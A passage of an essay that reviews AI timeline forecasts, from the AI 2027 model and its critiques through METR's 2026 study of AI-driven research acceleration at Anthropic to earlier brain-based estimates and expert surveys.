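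Even so, both forecasters got a median of 2027. Shrinking doubling times help to explain why, because a curve that heads for infinity this way passes a low target and a much higher one at nearly the same time. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings, which last 73 months at a steady 4.5 months each, but only 37 months if the first takes 4.5 months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last. Jurkovic's lower level would come about 28 months earlier than Lifland's under steady growth, but only eight months earlier under the shrinking doublings.

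Lifland and colleagues also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development, which made all the forecast dates earlier. With every quantity set to its median, the method gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth. After allowing for factors the methods left out, Lifland gave an overall median of 2030 and Jurkovic gave 2028.

### Titotal's critique and the reply

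In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this forecast. One objection was that the forecasters had given far too much weight to a particular superexponential curve without good reasons. The recent speed-up in METR's data could be a temporary bump, or the start of a faster but steady exponential.

Titotal also ran the method backwards from 2025. The superexponential curve poorly matched the horizons METR had already measured, which a curve describing horizon growth should roughly reproduce. The method also wrongly estimated AI's speedup of research at below 1 for earlier years, which would mean that AI tools once made researchers slower than they would have been without AI.

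The starting horizon, H₀, is the forecast's main piece of evidence, yet it has surprisingly little effect on the date. The limit d / (1 − r) doesn't contain H₀, so the curve reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts. If the horizon in 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, or 60 billion times shorter, the curve with the same first doubling time would reach ten working years in 45 months instead of 37.

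The forecasters replied in December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They traced the poor fit to a programming error. Their code estimated how much AI would speed up research between the present, when the factor was 1.1, and the arrival of a superhuman coder, when it would be 8.5. Halfway between the two, the code used 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Correcting the error moved the median forecast nine months later and made the superexponential curve fit the past much better. They admitted that the good fit was partly luck, since they hadn't tested it before publishing.

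They answered that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as horizons grow, then an AI with a horizon of nanoseconds must be on an earlier, slower part of the curve, and the whole curve should shift to a later date. This is a fair answer to the thought experiment, but it also means that the forecast depends almost entirely on the current doubling time and *r*, and they had the least evidence for *r*.

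They withdrew one argument for superexponential growth as mistaken and called their original reasoning underdeveloped, but they now thought they should have given such growth a probability above 45%. They also agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the past data and lead to very different conclusions.

Titotal's broader complaint was that people should not base life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor proper validation behind it. They should make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that such decisions can't wait. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to act on some view of how soon AI will change the profession, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that the change is far away. I think both are right about the part they emphasise:

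 a rough model can improve on a guess, and its output still deserves little confidence when a plausible change in one number moves it by years.

Criticism moved the forecast later. An earlier round of changes, prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, had already moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to February 2029. Most of that delay came from allowing for diminishing returns, since each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find. Correcting the programming error moved the median to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Both corrections lowered the growth rate but left the starting value and the level unchanged.

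### Later dates, then earlier ones

The group published a replacement, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December 2025. It projects the horizon trend against "effective compute" rather than over time. Effective compute is the amount of training compute that present-day methods would need to produce a given level of ability, so it rises when companies find better methods or buy more chips. The model uses the horizon trend only to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The date then depends on how quickly a company reaches that amount.

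With Lifland's median values and superexponential growth in both models, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five years:

- About two years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, where the old model had counted only labour.
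- About one year came from revised estimates, mostly of how the horizon grows. Slower progress than expected on the 80% horizon accounted for 0.6 years of this.

Nearly all of the delay therefore came from expecting slower progress. That change was due mostly to rethinking how AI research works, and in small part to new data.

The shape of the curve still mattered a lot. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve with an exponential one and changed nothing else, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030, even with the exponential curve. Someone who rejects the superexponential argument can therefore still arrive at an early date by assuming the recent pace will continue.

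In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, after METR enlarged its task suite and tested new models. Kokotajlo had also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

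The simple formula roughly shows how much each change contributed to Kokotajlo's forecast. With ten doublings to go, shortening each from 5.5 months to 4 saves 15 months. Lowering the level from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings and saves about six months, so the growth rate again accounts for most of the change.

The time horizon that AI would have to reach remained the weakest part of the forecast. Kokotajlo had asked in December, "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" Lifland required around 125 years. A commenter who collects data on how AI speeds up research called both Lifland's figure and Kokotajlo's three years complete overkill, and Kokotajlo agreed about Lifland's. Going from one year to 125 takes about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. No measurement could show which figure was right, because the forecasters disagreed about how tasks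 in a test suite relate to the work of a whole company.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

By August 2026 the group was relying less on time horizons, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave two reasons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve, which led to very different dates.

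Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so they extend the quantity (uplift − 1), which is the part that AI contributes. The formula is otherwise the same as before:

t = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift, U₀, was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when the Automated Coder arrived. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. These would take 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

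The date depends much less on the chosen level on this scale. The group's full model implies an uplift of 32 at the Automated Coder in the median case, and using 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. The argument about the curve's shape also matters less, because the curve should stay close to exponential until shortly before that point.

But the starting value now matters much more, and nobody has measured it well. A METR study found uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April, employees estimated their uplift at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, raising the starting uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the date from May 2029 to September 2027. Uplift is also getting harder to measure.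 METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time a single task takes is no longer a good guide to how much they get done.

The doubling time is based largely on the same surveys. Anthropic's employees reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model in the survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower. The estimated doubling time will be too short if employees exaggerate AI's contribution more as excitement grows, though exaggerating by a constant factor would not affect it.

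The third method used revenue. The leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guessed what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the uncertain numbers for all three methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

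The final forecasts combined the three methods with each forecaster's own adjustments:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were both about half a year earlier than in April. The change of method had moved the dates only slightly. Kokotajlo's median is also earlier than the May 2028 date from the simple uplift formula, mainly because in the full model AI speeds up its own development along the way.

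These dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier updates had left this unclear, and some of the forecasters had assumed it while others had not thought much about it. A government that restricted training, or a company that paused it, would delay the Automated Coder without showing that any of the four choices was wrong.

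## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

A forecaster who extends a trend in time horizons or coding uplift assumes that the past rate of progress is a good guide to the future rate. But AI now does part of the research that determines this rate. If better AI speeds up research and faster research improves AI, progress could accelerate, and a simple extrapolation would give dates that are too late. Progress could also slow if diminishing returns outweigh AI's help, which would make the dates too early. In November 2026, METR published a detailed study of how strong the feedback between AI and research already is at Anthropic, and several forecasters changed their dates within days.

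### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, divides the loop into three stages:

1. A more capable AI supplies more research labour, by doing tasks itself or by making human researchers faster. Davidson adjusts labour for quality, so an hour of better work counts as more labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort. It increases it less than proportionally, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.
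3. More effort produces a more capable AI, which supplies still more labour.

Davidson's key question is whether this loop can accelerate with computing power held fixed. A company can go faster by buying more chips, but if the loop needs ever more chips, chip production limits its speed.

A little algebra gives the condition. Suppose that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies research labour by *a*, and that the next point takes *b* times as much effort as the last one did. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With compute fixed, each point multiplies effort by a^0.55, so

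time for the next point / time for the last point = b / a^0.55

Progress accelerates if a^0.55 is greater than *b*. Say each point adds 10% to labour (*a* = 1.1), which adds 5.4% to effort. If each point needs 4% more effort than the last (*b* = 1.04), then after 50 points, each takes about half as long as at the start. If each needs 7% more (*b* = 1.07), then after 50 points, each takes more than twice as long. The two cases differ by only three percentage points, and nobody knows *a* or *b* well enough to say which applies.

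Davidson expects AI progress to become much faster if AI fully automates AI research, whether or not progress then keeps accelerating. The claim that AI will soon automate AI research is therefore separate from the claim that progress will then accelerate until there is superintelligence, and evidence for the first may give little support to the second.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received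 access to try them.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of METR's study, reports that the AECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

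In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He adds that these models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old pace, as one could if the chart showed only public models.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates METR's uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which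 would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress was also rather slow for a time before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

Most of the team nevertheless concluded, partly from evidence they could not publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where AI is furthest ahead.

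METR then guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a good deal in late 2025. Staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

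AI was still mostly helping people do research. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". METR (2026) also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, despite a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an AI could possibly design and develop its own successor, but that this is "not inevitable".

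Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible if the methods work as well as METR thinks. But the redactions cover METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so readers have to take that figure largely on trust. They have some reason to trust it, since METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions. However, METR received free use of Anthropic's models, and one team member had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

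Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. It sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a document published in August, the company said that AI had not yet sped up its research by that much. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

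### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is a METR employee but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version.

The calculation treats effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so their growth rates add. Suppose algorithms used to account for two thirds of the growth and training compute for one third. If total growth doubles while training compute grows as before, algorithms must contribute 2 − 1/3 = 5/3 of the old total, or 2.5 times as much as before. If they used to account for half, they must improve three times as fast. These shares are illustrative, but they reproduce Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens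 to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Labour is only one of the things that produce better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the required speed-up. A two- to threefold speed-up therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

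Finally, researchers who make faster progress use up the easy improvements faster. A fixed uplift would therefore double the pace only for a while, and the company would need a growing uplift to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra roughly estimates that, after several months of faster progress, the uplift needed today is 10, though substantially higher or lower values are plausible.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Giving every researcher nine colleagues would not have the same effect, because ten people don't produce ten times as much as one. Anthropic probably could not have achieved an uplift of 10 by hiring any number of people.

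Anthropic employees' own reports agree surprisingly well with the estimate. In informal polls in October, they put their uplift from the best internal model at about 12 on average, up from 4 in the company's April survey. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had warned in an earlier article about its own survey of AI users that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

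Code output gives a lower bound on uplift that doesn't rely on people's own estimates of their speed. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, found that several standard economic models all implied an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful now that AI can write a long program as easily as a short one.

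### Experiment compute as a rival explanation

Cotra's squaring step holds only if experiment compute, which researchers use to try out ideas, stayed on trend. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it almost certainly did not. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute alone would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

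This assumption accounts for much of the gap between the two estimates. If experiment compute grows above its trend by the same factor as labour, the two square roots in Cotra's formula multiply back to the factor itself, and nothing needs squaring:

| Required speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift if experiment compute stays on trend | Labour uplift if experiment compute grows equally |
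|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |

These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which would raise both columns.

Tadepalli later extended the argument by dividing credit for the speed-up between AI and compute. Under Greenblatt's exponents, AI accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45% if a company increases its research compute in proportion to AI uplift. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the follow-up, applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, which leaves 44% of the total for AI and 36% for compute.

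The split assumes that extra compute costs the same however much Anthropic buys, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. The company has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company will add less compute and AI's share of the credit will be larger. But that share would reach METR's 80% only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. The interviews support Tadepalli, since one researcher said that code was no longer a bottleneck and only ideas and compute were.

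Anthropic's records could largely settle the disagreement. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which might have helped, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. Until someone publishes how much compute was used for experiments over time, the table's two right-hand columns are both possible, though Tadepalli's column seems closer to how a company would behave.

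When research speeds up because a company has more compute for experiments, AI may still be part of the cause, since it may be the reason the chips became worth buying. The company can quickly move chips from other uses to experiments at first, but it can't keep doing so once most of them are there. An acceleration that needs extra compute at every step will therefore fade sooner than one driven by labour alone.

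### What researchers would give up

Tadepalli also thinks the reported uplifts are far too high. By the formula above, a uniform sevenfold speed-up of researchers is worth as much as multiplying experiment compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11. A company with that uplift would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its best AI. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about how much less it helps to add researchers than to speed them up, the company would also rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade.

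When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The same formula gives an uplift of (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55), or about 1.3, for the compute answer and nearly the same value for the headcount answer.

This method is better than asking people how many times faster they work, since people asked for a multiple tend to give a large one. But the baseline is GPT-5.2, so the figure leaves out whatever that model already contributed. The figure also comes from another company, where AI may help less. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher.

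An uplift of 1.3 could not explain METR's result, even with the extra chips. On its own, it would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. If experiment compute also grew 1.3 times above trend, algorithms would improve 1.3 times as fast. Assuming that algorithms supply two thirds of overall progress, that progress would be about 1.2 times as fast, well short of METR's 1.9. Someone who accepts the survey as a guide to Anthropic must therefore think that METR overestimated the acceleration or that hiring and luck produced much of it. An uplift of perhaps 3, combined with a large increase in experiment compute, fits more of the evidence than either 1.3 or 12.

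Google DeepMind's recovery is also hard to reconcile with a very large uplift. Many observers had stopped counting it among the leaders, but its Gemini 4 models reached the top of several benchmarks this autumn. If better internal models gave Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive advantage in research, DeepMind should have fallen further behind with its weaker ones. Tadepalli takes the recovery as evidence that AI uplift doesn't yet determine who leads, but allows that DeepMind's unreleased models may still lag.

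### What the study changes about the loop

Davidson thinks METR's findings suggest that gains in AI capability increase research labour much more than previously thought. Research labour seems to have grown a great deal while the capability index rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress.

The findings are less informative about how far labour can replace compute. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without such growth. But if compute caps the pace of progress at several times today's, that limit would not have shown up yet. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers can't discover or use them without bigger training runs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent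 further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, and one year is too short to test for a cap at several times the present pace.

Doubts about AI's contribution don't necessarily weaken the case for an intelligence explosion. If progress doubled with little extra labour, then research effort must produce more capability than people thought, which strengthens the last stage of the loop. Davidson notes that this reasoning fails if the doubling came from a speed-up in other inputs, such as hiring or experiment compute. Tadepalli's objection is of this kind, so it weakens the case for both a self-sustaining loop and a large uplift. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

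### The November forecast

On 10 November the AI Futures Project published new forecasts based mainly on METR's study. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Counting 80% of the extra 0.9 in the AECI ratio gives about the same figure. This put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

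They estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could replace the best human researchers, would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
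| Extend the growing amount of uplift that each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming an explosion driven by software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line method is the most informative for a sceptic because it assumes no further acceleration from automation. It still gives a date in 2027 because the recent pace is so much faster than the old one. The two dates differ because only one of the calculations allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

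In the last method, the forecasters discarded every simulated run that didn't have the observed speed-up. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later, because the speed-up rose more slowly to 1.7 in the remaining runs.

Discarding the runs that miss an observation corrects a model only if some of its runs describe the world properly. When over 96% of them miss, the model's structure may be wrong, and the remaining runs may match the observation for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. The filter also uses 1.7, the estimate of AI's part of the speed-up, as if it were measured. With Tadepalli's 44% in place of METR's 80%, that estimate would be about 1.4, and a different set of runs would pass the filter.

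The six methods in the table are less independent than they appear, because nearly all of them use METR's study or Anthropic's own data. If the AECI exaggerates Anthropic's acceleration, or the company's staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason. METR's study is strong enough to justify moving forecasts substantially earlier, but it gives weaker support for any particular month.

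All the forecasters now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will exist before 2028.

### From AI research to everything else

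The forecast for TED-AI implies very fast progress from an SAR to TED-AI. A system that matches top experts at virtually everything would also match top AI researchers, so TED-AI should not arrive before an SAR. If an SAR exists by the end of 2027, the chance that TED-AI does too must therefore be at least as high as the forecasters' 35% to 65%. If the SAR came in September, AI would have less than four months to go from excelling at one occupation to excelling at nearly all of them.

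The AI Futures Model treats this as another milestone of AI research. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would make research much faster, which would produce better general methods, and those methods would work in law or medicine as well as in programming. Tadepalli points out that people who expect superintelligence much later usually reject this step. They think AI would run short of data from other fields, which better AI researchers can't produce by computation alone. METR studied the automation of AI research at one company, so its findings give those people no reason to change their minds about other fields.

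One argument for the faster view is that an SAR needs research taste, which is a form of judgement. A company that knew how to train research taste would have learned something about training judgement in general.

Taste in AI research is unusually easy to practise, because a researcher can often test a hunch with a small experiment and get a measured result within days. A lawyer may wait years to learn whether a contract was well drafted, and a manager may never find out whether another candidate would have done better. More computing power does not shorten these waits. A superhuman AI researcher might get around this by finding methods that learn from far fewer examples, or from records that companies already have. Nobody has yet shown that it could do so for most occupations.

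The SAR forecast has more evidence behind it than the TED-AI forecast. AI research produces plenty of data, so a forecaster can extend its trends and be wrong by a year or two. The step to TED-AI has no comparable trend, and the figures of 35% to 65% mostly reflect how far the forecasters trust their model outside AI research. A reader could accept their SAR date and still put TED-AI several years later.

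### A deliberate slowdown

The forecasters' condition that nobody deliberately slows down was already in question when they wrote it. In September, during METR's study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to improve AI more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the large initial run that produces a new base model.

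The AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two and a half weeks of delay.

The effect is probably so small because the feedback loop continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers still have their current models and can still run smaller experiments, and they can use whatever they discover when pretraining starts in January. Other companies can also continue their work. Such a delay hardly changes the forecast, but it may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix its security.

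Another of Amodei's measures affects the loop more directly. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which delays the model's contribution to that research. The wait would take up about 8% of the time between models if a new one arrived every six months, and about 23% if one arrived every two months.

Limits on experiment compute would slow research more than either measure, and Tadepalli's follow-up favours this kind of regulation. By Greenblatt's formula, halving research compute would slow software progress by 27%, so a year's progress would take more than 16 months. If Cotra is right that labour explains most of the acceleration, companies could compensate with better AI researchers, but they would need about 1.8 times as much labour to restore the old pace.

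## How earlier forecasts fared, and whether any deserve belief

Forecasters have put dates on human-level AI since the 1960s, and every date that has passed was too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online list, includes predictions by two founders of the field. Herbert Simon expected in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky expected in 1970 that a machine would match average human intelligence by 1978. The record would be one-sided however skilled the forecasters were, because no forecast can be shown to be too late until human-level AI arrives.

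Simon and Minsky had no measured trend on which to base their forecasts. Later forecasters wanted something to measure, and several chose the human brain, the only system known to have human-level intelligence.

### Brains as a yardstick

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain from that of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement, and Moravec estimated that a computer program would need about a billion instructions per second to do this as well. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the part of the retina that does this work. If the rest of the brain calculates at the same rate per gram, it does the equivalent of 75 trillion instructions per second, which Moravec rounded up to 100 trillion. With similar estimates for other animals, he could compare each generation of computers to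 an insect, a mouse or a monkey, and extend the trend in computing power per dollar until it reached the figure for a human.

In 1988, Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010, based on a lower estimate of the brain's computing power. The 1998 calculation moved the date for cheap hardware of the required power to the 2020s. The hardware forecast was excellent, since a gaming graphics card from 2022 does about 80 trillion calculations per second. But the card alone does not provide a humanlike mind, and the AI systems that now do skilled work needed months of training on far larger machines.

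In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative AI. The report became known as "biological anchors" because it based its estimates on several quantities from biology. Cotra's central estimate was that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The lowest anchor was the computation a person's brain performs over thirty years of growing up, or about 10⁹ seconds, which comes to roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest was the computation that all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. For most of the anchors in between, Cotra assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and estimated the training it would need from the behaviour of existing networks.

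Cotra weighted the anchors, favoring the middle ones, to produce a probability distribution for the compute required. To get a date, she separately forecast how much compute a developer could afford as chips became cheaper, budgets grew and better algorithms reduced the requirement. The median date was around 2050.

The anchors are so far apart that the forecast date depends largely on their weights. If effective compute grew tenfold every two years, a developer would reach the evolution anchor 34 years after the lifetime anchor. Nobody had measured which anchor was right, so Cotra set the weights by judgement.

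Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation in very different ways, so the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. Defenders of the report replied that it was meant to set bounds. If even a search as wasteful as evolution would eventually produce intelligence, then the date when someone can afford 10⁴¹ FLOP is a rough upper limit. This is a reasonable defence of the upper limit, but it does not support the report's median forecast.

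Later systems support Yudkowsky on the lower anchor. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times Cotra's figure for a human childhood, and GPT-4 could not have done most jobs. Yet its successors have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, using a tiny fraction of the compute in the evolution anchor. One could not infer from a count of operations that a person learns from much less data than these models do, or that the models know far more than any person.

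By 2022 Cotra's median had moved to about 2040. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" kept the general structure of Cotra's model but replaced the biology with scaling laws, which are measured relations between a model's training compute and its errors. Its default inputs gave a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, though Epoch's staff did not present this as their overall view. None of these dates has passed. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, all three will probably have been too late, though the date Moravec gave in 1988 was too early.

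### What the surveys asked

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, asking when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents also thought it 75% likely that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of reaching that level, and 10% likely that they would do so within two.

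Of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and only 29 were among the field's 100 most-cited authors. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that the conference-goers were predisposed to early dates. They also had a response rate of 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors. The conference-goers' median date was 2040 and the most-cited authors' was 2050, so the choice of whom to ask made a difference of about a decade.

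The choice of average changed the result even more. Müller and Bostrom let respondents name any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean year for a 50% chance to 2081, compared with a median of 2040. Later surveys fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls, so the published "expert forecast" depends partly on the analysts' choices.

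AI Impacts, a research group, ran much larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. It used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The table gives the date by which each group saw a 50% chance.

| Survey taken | What AI must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
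| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
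| 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, better than 90th-percentile professionals, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |

Survey respondents seem to pay limited attention to the definition they are given. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes the 2019 survey, in which a separate team set a much lower bar than AI Impacts had in 2016. Respondents still gave almost the same date. If they had been estimating when AI would meet the stated condition, they should have given a date years earlier for the easier one.

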